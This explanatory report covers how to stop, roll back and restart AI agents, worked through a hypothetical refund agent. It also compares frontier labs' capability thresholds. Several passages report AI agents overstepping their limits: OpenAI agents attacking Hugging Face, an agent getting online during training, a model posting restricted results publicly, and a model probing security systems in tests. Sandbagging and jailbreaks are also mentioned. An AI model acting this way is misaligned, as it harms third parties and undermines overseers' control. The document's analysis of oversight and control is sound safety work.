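| Narrower permissions | The team knows which action is going wrong | Staff do that action by hand |
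| Human approval | Most of the agent's proposals are good, but some are harmful | Customers wait while staff check each proposal |
| Fewer users | The trouble comes from one group of customers or one type of claim | Honest customers in that group wait |
| Older version | The fault began with a known change, and the old version is safe | Customers lose the fixes and features added since |
| Full stop | Nobody knows the cause, or the agent is doing things it has no permission to do | Everybody waits for staff |

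Narrowing the agent's permissions is usually the least disruptive response. If impostors are collecting refunds on their own cards, the engineers can remove the agent's permission to edit orders. A clerk would then have to mark orders as refunded.

Human approval takes a lot of staff time. If a clerk needs two minutes to check a proposed refund, checking 2,000 a day takes 67 hours, or about eight full-time clerks. With only two clerks, each refund would get less than 30 seconds, and they would probably approve nearly everything. Approval therefore suits a small share of requests, such as refunds above $100.

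A company that restricts users' access to an agent must decide whom to exempt. O'Brien and colleagues work through two invented incidents. In one, people misuse a model by running it as an agent, and the company cuts the number of requests each customer can make per hour. It exempts customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers keep getting dangerous information out of a model, and the company decides against leaving approved customers connected because the attackers might take over their accounts. The shop would face the same choice if it let only long-standing customers use the agent. That would keep out fraudsters with new accounts, but impostors could still get in by using long-standing customers' accounts.

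Returning to an older version works well when the fault has no lasting effects. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change. Engineers rolled it back, and service returned to normal after about 20 minutes of errors for gpt-4.1-mini and 35 for ChatGPT's search. The change had gone to machines that mainly ran low-priority work but also served some customers. A list of everything that depends on a system helps its owners avoid such surprises when they change it or switch it off.

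O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing the older version too if it is unclear whether it is any safer. They advise companies to prepare fallbacks for a full stop, such as a less capable system or human operators, and to help safety-critical customers switch first. The shop could keep a simple non-AI program that refunds any item the warehouse has scanned as returned. If the program handled half of the 2,000 daily requests, staff would have to handle only the other 1,000.

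The most drastic measures O'Brien and colleagues list include cutting the power and destroying the model and its data. The shop shouldn't delete anything, since it needs the agent's records to find out whom it paid.

When nobody knows the cause, the manager should usually start with the full stop and relax it later. If she blocks all payments and the engineers find an hour later that only parcel claims are affected, she can let the agent handle everything else. Starting with the mildest response and working upwards would lose the shop money during each failed attempt.

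Customers will accept a stop more easily if they know it can happen. O'Brien and colleagues recommend providing for such stops in contracts. A shop that promises refunds within minutes makes it harder to switch off its agent, whereas promising them "usually within minutes, and always within five days" gives the manager time to handle refunds without it.

### Who may stop the agent, and who covers nights

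O'Brien and colleagues want one clear owner for the whole process. They suggest a security operations centre, a team that monitors a company's systems, typically around the clock. A small online shop probably can't afford one, even though its agent pays refunds overnight too.

Suppose 400 of the day's 2,000 requests arrive between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., or about 44 an hour. If an alert comes at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 7 a.m., the agent handles about 350 more requests. The clerk who checks refunds is asleep, so night alerts have to be based on events that software can count, such as refunds to a newly changed card or claims about missing parcels.

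The plan should also cover the possibility that nobody answers:

| Minutes after the alert | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The alert system phones the manager on duty |
| 10 | If she hasn't answered, it phones the engineer on call |
| 20 | If neither has answered, it phones the head of customer service |
| 30 | If nobody has shown that the alert is false, the software blocks all payments |

The last row matters most. Without it, the agent keeps running when nobody answers the phone, even if the only reason is a dead battery. If the shop can't find people to cover nights, it could limit what the agent can do after 10 p.m., for example by letting it pay only small refunds and holding larger ones until morning.

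Each person on the list needs the authority to stop the agent without anyone else's approval. She also needs to know that her boss won't blame her for a false alarm. Restarting the agent can require more agreement. The shop could ask for two signatures, one from somebody who had no part in the launch.

The company that supplies the model may also stop the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that checks whether agents are following their instructions and can halt a conversation if they seem not to be. With some types of connection to the model, the system can stop the conversation automatically. With others it only alerts the developer, and one widely used type isn't covered. The shop's engineers should find out which type they have and decide who will receive the supplier's alerts, so that these aren't missed as Knight Capital's 97 e-mails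 were.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule much like the one in the last row of that table after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rule. Automated monitors check what models do during training and testing, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

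This is nearly a complete rollback criterion. It has a signal, a time limit and an action. Staff who are still arguing when the time runs out have to pause, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But the published version doesn't name one person who must act, so three teams that receive the same alert may each expect another to deal with it.

For models at least as capable as one called Sol, the rule covers tests that involve tools and all training by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). For a stronger model, Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, though this varies a lot. If the refund agent cost $200 a day to run, monitoring at a similar rate would add $40 a day, which is less than the cost of one wrong refund.

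A month later, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised internet access during training. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes the company's report on the incident. An alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful outside query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they were about two hours late.

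The monitoring worked, and somebody saw the alert almost at once. Stan doesn't explain what happened in the next two hours. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed the automatic stop had worked. To guard against that, the shop's plan can require whoever answers an alert to check that payments have stopped.

In November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the new system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how it works. Every research job has an identifier, which the monitors send to Control Room if the job should stop. The next time that job asks the model for output, the system checks its permission and refuses. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of looking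 them up for each request.

For the refund agent at full volume, these delays would have very different results:

| Time before the agent stops | Further requests | Cost if it wrongly pays them all |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | Fewer than one | About $50 |
| 30 minutes | 42 | $2,500 |
| 2.5 hours | About 210 | $12,500 |

The comparison makes Control Room look better than it is, because the two times measure different things. The two and a half hours began with the alert and included the time people took to decide. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitor has decided. If a manager with a 35-second switch hesitates for two hours, 167 requests still get through. Control Room shortens the whole process only when the monitor pauses a job by itself, which 凤凰网 reports it can do when the risk is high enough.

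Stopping the agent quickly also matters less when the fault is mild. If the agent's error rate has risen from 1% to 3%, the next 210 requests will produce about six wrong refunds, four more than usual. The shop would gain more by finding such a fault a day sooner than by stopping the agent two hours faster.

Control Room is also built to fail closed, so models get no permission to continue if it breaks down or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. That wouldn't help if a monitor failed to send the instruction. The refund agent's payment system could likewise refuse any payment when it can't confirm that the agent is still allowed to make one. A fault in the permission check would then stop all refunds. This is acceptable for a shop, but an agent that dispatches ambulances would need a fallback that takes over at once.

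### Why a rollback doesn't undo what the agent did

A rollback changes which version handles the next request. OpenAI's 2025 rollback was enough because the fault had only made requests fail, so there was nothing to reverse. But an agent often fails by completing an action it shouldn't have, and a rollback does not recover money that has reached a customer's bank account or retract a message that a customer has read.

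OpenAI warns in its developer guide that its monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor detects a problem. It tells developers to stop sending actions for that conversation, not to retry automatically, and to keep the records. Somebody then has to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

Some of the refund agent's actions are easy to reverse. Others need a compensating action, a new step that offsets the earlier one without erasing it.

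| What the agent did | What staff can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Marked an order as refunded | Restore the old entry from the log | Nothing, if nobody relied on the entry |
| Paid a customer who had no right to the money | Cancel the payment if it is still waiting, or ask for the money back | Some customers won't pay |
| Refused a customer who had a right to the money | Pay, apologise and cover any bank fees | The customer may have gone elsewhere |
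| Changed the card on an order | Restore the old card and tell the customer | Money already sent to the impostor |
| Sent one customer another's address | Tell both customers and ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient has seen it |

The order of these steps can matter. If an impostor changed the card on an order and collected the refund, staff have to restore the real customer's card before paying her, or the impostor will get a second refund. Staff should generally work backwards from the agent's last action, because later actions often depend on earlier ones.

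The shop also needs to keep two clerks from both correcting the same mistake. If each correction carries the number of the payment it offsets, the payment system can reject a second correction with the same number. The faulty agent shouldn't help with the clean-up, however quick it would be, until the engineers know what went wrong.

Asking for money back isn't always worthwhile. If a clerk spends 20 minutes on each attempt, at $30 an hour, and 30% of attempts succeed, the shop spends $10 to recover an average of $18 on a $60 refund. It would lose money, on average, pursuing refunds below about $33. The plan can set that limit in advance. It can also include a rule for customers who received too much through no fault of their own, and many shops would sensibly let them keep the money.

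Information is the hardest thing to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a harmless example. An internal model had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but it posted a new method for a programming contest on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several contestants had already seen and used the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite the post, including one by a competitor's AI model. If the post had contained a customer's address, closing it quickly would not have stopped people who had already seen the address from using it.

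### Tasks in progress and sub-agents

When the manager switches the agent off, it will almost always be in the middle of a task. Suppose it has just paid a refund but hasn't yet marked the order as refunded. A clerk who takes over sees an open request and pays the customer again. Temporal's *See what’s happening. Control what happens next* describes a similar problem with orders, where the payment has gone through but nobody has started to pack the goods. Staff then search logs and databases and ask other teams what happened. Temporal sells software that records each completed step, so staff can see where a task stopped, and lets them pause and recover the task.

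Whatever software the shop uses, it can have the agent record each step just before starting it and again when it finishes. If a payment has a first entry but no second one after a stop, it may or may not have gone through, so a clerk checks with the bank before doing anything else. The refund agent's kill switch should block new payments at once but still let the system record those it has already made.

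Some agents start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a job. A refund agent might use one to read courier records and another to write to customers. Switching off the main agent may leave these running, and one could keep promising refunds that the shop won't pay. Control Room avoids part of this problem by applying the stop to the whole job. The shop can do the same by giving every sub-agent the job's identifier and checking it before each action.

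Another safeguard is to block access at the payment system instead of inside the agent. Once the payment system has cancelled the agent's login, it rejects every payment that uses that login, no matter which sub-agent submits it. The manager also has to cancel payments already in the queue, because the top-ranked failure in the pre-mortem was payments going out after a shutdown.

She then needs to confirm that the stop worked. OpenAI notes that a request marked as paused in its system is only one for which the block has been registered, and that developers should check their own records to see whether the agent stopped. At the shop, the best evidence is the bank's list of payments. If the list shows no new payments ten minutes after the shutdown, and the queue is empty, the agent has probably stopped paying.

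### Delaying and capping actions

Since many actions are hard to reverse, the shop can make the agent wait before it completes them. If the shop holds each refund for an hour before sending the money, about 83 refunds, together worth $5,000, are easy to cancel at any moment. A manager who stops the agent within 30 minutes of the first bad refund would lose nothing.

The delay helps only if it lasts until somebody finds the problem. An hour is long enough for signals that software can count but too short for the clerk's daily check. False claims about missing parcels take five days to detect, so the shop would have to hold those refunds for five days. It could reasonably hold them only for customers with new accounts and pay everyone else straight away, so that fewer honest customers wait.

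A cap on payouts limits the loss even when nobody notices a problem. O'Brien and colleagues include limits on how many outside actions a model can take in a given time. The refund agent normally pays about $5,000 an hour, so the shop might cap it at $7,500 to allow for busy periods. If fraudsters sent 1,000 false claims in an hour, the cap would reduce the loss from $60,000 to at most $7,500. It would not stop a slow fraud of $1,200 a day, which is too small to trigger the cap.

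Both measures make the agent less useful, and customers will notice a delay every day but rarely the fraud it prevents. The shop should probably use them only for actions that are both large and hard to reverse.

### Rehearsing the stop

A kill switch that nobody has tested may not work. In September, OpenAI's staff found out during a real incident that an automatic stop hadn't happened. A drill might have revealed the fault earlier, depending on what caused it. Two days before the incident, according to Stan, California's governor had signed an order directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

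The shop could hold its first drill during the small release, when a mistake affects few customers, and repeat it every three months and before each wider release. Somebody sends a false alert without warning the manager on duty. An observer records when she answered, when she used the switch, when the last payment went out and when the first clerk took over a request. These times are more useful than a simple "passed" because they show which part of the response was slow.

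The team should hold at least one drill at night and one in which the first person on the list doesn't answer. It should also practise undoing the agent's work. An engineer can create ten test refunds, some of them half finished, and ask a clerk to find and correct them all using only the log. If she finds only eight, the log is missing information needed to find the other two.

Rehearsing on a test copy is safer than rehearsing on the live system, but it can miss faults such as a manager whose login works only on the test system. A short live drill in a quiet hour delays few customers. If the agent receives 44 requests an hour, a 15-minute stop makes about 11 customers wait.

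### Restart conditions

After a stop, anyone who wants the agent back has a reason to decide that the evidence justifies a restart. Restart conditions written before launch make it harder to settle for too little evidence. They should require the team to find the cause, show that the repair works, and show that staff have dealt with the harm already done.

OpenAI's withdrawal of an internal model, which the company described in July 2026, shows what a careful return can involve. The model worked by itself for very long periods, and a limited group of staff were using it under monitoring. It took unwanted actions that the company's tests hadn't revealed, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring it, the company did four things:

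- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, and can pause it, instead of judging each action separately.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

With the new safeguards in place, OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. These caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious failures of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

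This is a sensible sequence, and the shop could copy most of it. But OpenAI decided for itself that the remaining failures were minor, and it gave no figures. It also didn't say that it had written any of these conditions before the pause. The case is good evidence that a company can withdraw an agent and bring it back in stages, but weaker evidence that written conditions made it do so. The safeguards applied to internal use of one model. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face by agents it was testing on the same day that it published its account of these safeguards.

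Replays are also less reliable for agents than for ordinary software. OpenAI notes that the model won't necessarily repeat a bad action in a replay, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructed setting isn't exact. Suppose the refund agent mishandled 20 cases and the team replays each one 30 times. If all 600 runs are clean, the average failure rate on those cases is probably below 0.5%, by the rule of three. For any single case, 30 clean runs rule out only rates above about 10%. The team should also write some similar new cases, since the engineers may have fixed the problem only for the exact wording that caused it.

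Kahn reports that after the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Red-teaming can find faults other than the known one. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI won't resume training the model involved and plans a new run instead. A plan should allow for the possibility that an agent is never restarted. It should set a date by which the agent must either meet the conditions for restarting or be retired, because otherwise engineers can go on repairing it indefinitely.

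Who decides on a restart also matters. In OpenAI's internal system, the user who gave the model its task can let it continue after a false alarm. This is quick and suits small interruptions, but the user wants the task finished, which may bias the decision. OpenAI's service for outside developers has no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. The shop could let the manager clear an obvious false alarm herself and require two signatures after any real fault.

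For the refund agent, the restart conditions could read:

> The agent may run again when the engineers have found and fixed the cause, the agent has passed 30 replays of every failed case and of 20 new ones, staff have corrected or written off every wrong payment, and the team has written a trigger for this failure. The customer-service manager and the head of accounts must both sign off on the restart. The agent restarts with 5% of requests. If these conditions are not met within 60 days, the shop retires the agent.

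A repaired agent is a new version, so it makes sense to restart it on a small share of the work, as in the first release. OpenAI likewise brought its research work back one task at a time after the July attack, checking each before it resumed. The shop could begin with returned items that the warehouse has already scanned, where mistakes are easiest to spot, and leave missing parcels until last.

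It also has to decide how to handle the backlog, which could reach 4,000 requests after two days without the agent. Staff should work through it, with help from the simple refund program, while the agent takes its 5% of new requests. Giving the whole backlog to the repaired agent on its first morning would be quickest, but it would defeat the purpose of restarting with a small share of requests.

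## Capability thresholds at the frontier labs

The refund agent's triggers depend on what it has done, such as paying five wrong refunds in a day. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have written triggers that depend on what a model is able to do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab has said it will require stronger safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, so a rule that took effect only after such harm had occurred would come too late.

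### From a dangerous ability to a rule

A lab works out how AI could cause a disaster and which ability would make that possible. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. The lab then tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the lab must add safeguards before release and, at the most dangerous levels, during development.

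To test what an attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available. It first runs quick automatic tests, with scores fixed beforehand that suggest a model may have reached the threshold. Experts can then investigate further, for instance with laboratory studies. The final decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A high score therefore leads to more discussion, whereas the fifth wrong refund at the shop settles the decision without any.

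METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists nine companies with capability thresholds, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Two of them, xAI and Magic, rely much more on benchmark scores than most of the others. A fixed score is harder to dispute, but a model can do well on a benchmark without being dangerous, or do badly because the testers didn't bring out its full abilities.

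### Three policies compared

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each dangerous ability, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In April 2026 Google added a lower set to catch less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and drops the company's earlier promise to pause.

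| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Abilities it covers | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Manipulation and AI research, among others | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group | Google's summary names nobody | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
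| What must follow | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | A safety review before release | For weapons, protections at least as strong as the present ones. For all models, regular risk reports |
| Withdrawing a model in use | No rule | No rule in the summary | No rule, but risk reports cover whether to continue |

The labs' standards use key terms that leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google's reviews must show that risks have fallen to "manageable levels". Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that for misuse and misalignment it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The shop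 would have the same problem if its rule let the refund agent run whenever the risk of fraud was sufficiently low.

The person who decides usually also wants the product to succeed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can make decisions without it. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the board and the trust that elects most of its members learn of the decision after the two executives have made it, except in some cases involving competitors, where the board and trust must approve it. Anthropic also shows the full risk report to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. Despite these checks, the chief executive makes the first decision at both companies. Barton and colleagues found some support for giving that decision to somebody who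 didn't start the project.

Who does the assessing at OpenAI is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team remains.

### Models already in use

A test before release can't show what a model will be able to do a year later, because users find better ways to prompt it and give it better tools. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It requires a new assessment if it significantly changes how people can use an existing model, for example by letting customers retrain it. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it will check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

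OpenAI's framework commits the company to look into the problem, but it doesn't require OpenAI to withdraw the model during the review, and it sets no deadline. The halt at the Critical level applies to "further development". If a model already on sale turned out to be Critical, the framework's ban on deployment without sufficient safeguards could be read as requiring OpenAI to withdraw it, or as covering only the decision to launch, which OpenAI would already have made. The only rollback procedures the framework requires are for changes to the company's own computer systems.

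All of this leaves the labs free to withdraw a model. OpenAI's leadership can do so, its board can order it, and its Safety Advisory Group has a fast track for urgent risks. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. It must also explain, in risk reports due every three to six months, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so it has a regular occasion to reconsider a model in use. The shop's manager is also free to withdraw an agent before anyone writes a rollback criterion, but the criterion would oblige her to do so once it was met.

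A lab that wanted such a rule could write something like this invented example:

> If new evidence means we can no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in a model that customers are using, the head of security limits the model to approved customers within 24 hours. We restore full access once outside testers have spent two weeks attacking the new safeguards without getting through. If this has not happened within 60 days, we withdraw the model.

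The first step is mild because, as O'Brien and colleagues warn, withdrawing a large model breaks products customers have built on it. The rule would be useless for a model the public can download, since the lab can't take back the copies.

OpenAI's newer rules for its own research come closer to this form. In November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline of its safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. The rule has a clear signal and a definite action, but it applies to training, not to a model that customers depend on. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties.

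### Anthropic turns on its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more capable. According to Anthropic (2026), ASL-3 mainly concerns people with modest resources and expertise who want to make chemical or biological weapons.

Until October 2024, the company specified its tests in advance. After that, it needed to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from the threshold. The change matters when results are unclear. Under the 2024 rule, unclear results are a reason to add safeguards, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would let the company carry on as before.

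The same month, Anthropic published a plan for the safeguards it would need:

- Access controls would vary with the customer and the purpose.
- Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, would check requests and answers as they came in and block dangerous ones.
- Slower monitoring would look at conversations in more detail afterwards.
- A response team would find and close jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's refusals.

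Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. It wasn't sure that any of them had crossed the capability threshold, but it could no longer make a strong case that they hadn't. Because it had written the plan seven months earlier, it had time to build the safeguards before it needed them. It also reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the standard. This is some of the best evidence that a written threshold can change what a lab does. However, the evidence comes from the lab itself, and a company worried about biological weapons might have built the classifiers anyway.

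The standard also became slightly easier to meet that month. From 14 May, Anthropic no longer required its ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider controlled by a state. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this, and that few employees could steal a model at all. The argument is reasonable, but the change shows that a company can follow its rule and adjust it at nearly the same time.

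Acting on doubt was easier here because the response was fairly inexpensive. Anthropic describes the costs of ASL-3 to its operations as reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model past the capability threshold would cause an average of $10 billion in harm without safeguards. Filters that cost $20 million and prevent half of that harm are worthwhile if the chance that the model is past the threshold exceeds 0.4%. A halt that costs $2 billion and prevents all of the harm is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 20%. On these numbers, a lab that puts the chance at 5% should install the filters and keep working. If halting were the policy's only response, it would be hard to justify acting at such a low probability.

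### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's capability thresholds turned out to be less clear than it had expected. In February 2026 it wrote that its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, since answering questions about a pathogen is different from growing one. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity", and found that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

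The threshold for automated research is harder still. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research doubles the pace of AI progress. To illustrate the second test, suppose the computing power behind new models and their efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic must also find it plausible that AI caused the doubling, rather than extra staff or money.

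In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model hasn't crossed the threshold if AI speeds up research but progress slows for other reasons, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has revised the definition twice since February. A definition that keeps changing is a problem for a precommitment, even when each change makes it clearer.

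In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of this threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to deal with ambiguity, because the company writes the report without first having to settle whether the model has crossed.

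Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as picking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Its first policy had required a safety margin large enough that a model with six times the effective computing power would still be below the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because nobody could reliably predict what the larger model could do.

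A more troubling possibility is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's framework requires testers to work around it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. That assumption would lead to more false alarms. It would also make uncertainty a reason for safeguards, as Anthropic's 2024 rule does.

### Had an OpenAI model already crossed the line?

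The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 turned the wording of OpenAI's framework into a public argument. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable one it hadn't. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for hacking. The framework gives two ways for a model to be Critical:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical systems without human help.
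- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when it has only a general goal.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety advocates thought the models seemed to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed that designation and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but he saw room for dispute because the attack might not have used the most severe kinds of flaws, such as those that give deep control of an operating system.

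OpenAI didn't answer the question directly. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was reviewing the attack with outside advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee, and would publish a technical report. In August it repeated that it had assessed Sol as High. It later said a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated as Critical, so by its own account neither of the models in the attack had that designation.

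OpenAI has a fair defence under the first definition, because an attack on one company doesn't show that a model can break into many critical systems. Its defence is weaker under the second. The agents planned and carried out a real attack without human guidance. The remaining questions are whether Hugging Face was well protected and whether the method was new, and the framework doesn't define either term. OpenAI could reduce such arguments by classifying a dozen past attacks before it tests the next model, just as the shop's clerks can label old refunds to see whether they agree on what counts as wrong.

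A dispute in February was also about wording. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach High for hacking, and critics said OpenAI had left out the required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving in internal use. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that these apply only when hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model hadn't shown this. In the framework, that phrase is part of the description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, since the safeguards are meant to address that risk, but the critics' reading follows the text more closely. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July attack had worked independently for days, so the February defence wouldn't cover them.

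### Astra reaches the Critical level

Two weeks after that argument, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a new model, Astra. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted before it was certain.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused internal work with it that didn't meet new security rules |
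| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra is Critical |
| By 4 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives strong evidence that Astra can exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Working with experts, Astra also got from a web page through a well-protected browser into the computer running it, and from an ordinary account to full control of an operating system.

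The evidence for the safeguards is good but less complete. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring on top of refusals. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, the company gave models very hard tasks and put security systems within reach to tempt them. Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. By the rule of three, even 100 runs without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

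OpenAI staged the release, at first giving Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Monitors can interrupt a task that seems to involve misuse or unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that they may also stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI thus accepted more false alarms in exchange for releasing the model. On 1 September it declined to say when Astra would come out. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported its release three days later.

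Whether OpenAI followed its written rule depends on when the rule required a halt. If it required one only after OpenAI confirmed that a model was Critical, the requirement came too late to matter, because OpenAI had restarted the large run four days before the confirmation. If it required one as soon as OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, OpenAI partly followed it by stopping some of the work on Astra and continuing the rest under tighter controls. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and that the safeguards now reduce the risk enough.

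The condition for ending the halt is weak in either case. Read literally, it is met once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, though another passage requires the safeguards to be sufficient as well. The 2025 framework doesn't contain that standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, 11 days after the first announcement, OpenAI still described the revision as future work. *Path to Astra* requires safeguards against attackers using the model and against the model acting without permission, but sets no figure that a model has to reach. OpenAI therefore wrote the restart condition and judged whether it had met it within the same few weeks. The shop tries to avoid this by writing its own condition before launch.

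The threshold changed some of what OpenAI did. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, the company began monitoring all of the model's tool use and applied its strictest security to that work, and it cites the finding as the reason. The longer pauses are harder to attribute to the threshold, because OpenAI says both the Astra results and the Hugging Face attack led to them. The attack might have led to a pause even without the framework.

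OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that labs should have to document their safety before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning. Whoever wants to continue would bear the burden of proof, even if no test had found cause for concern. OpenAI describes full safety cases, the detailed arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, and at the time it was still writing the rules for putting the idea into practice.

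## What happened when AI systems in use went wrong

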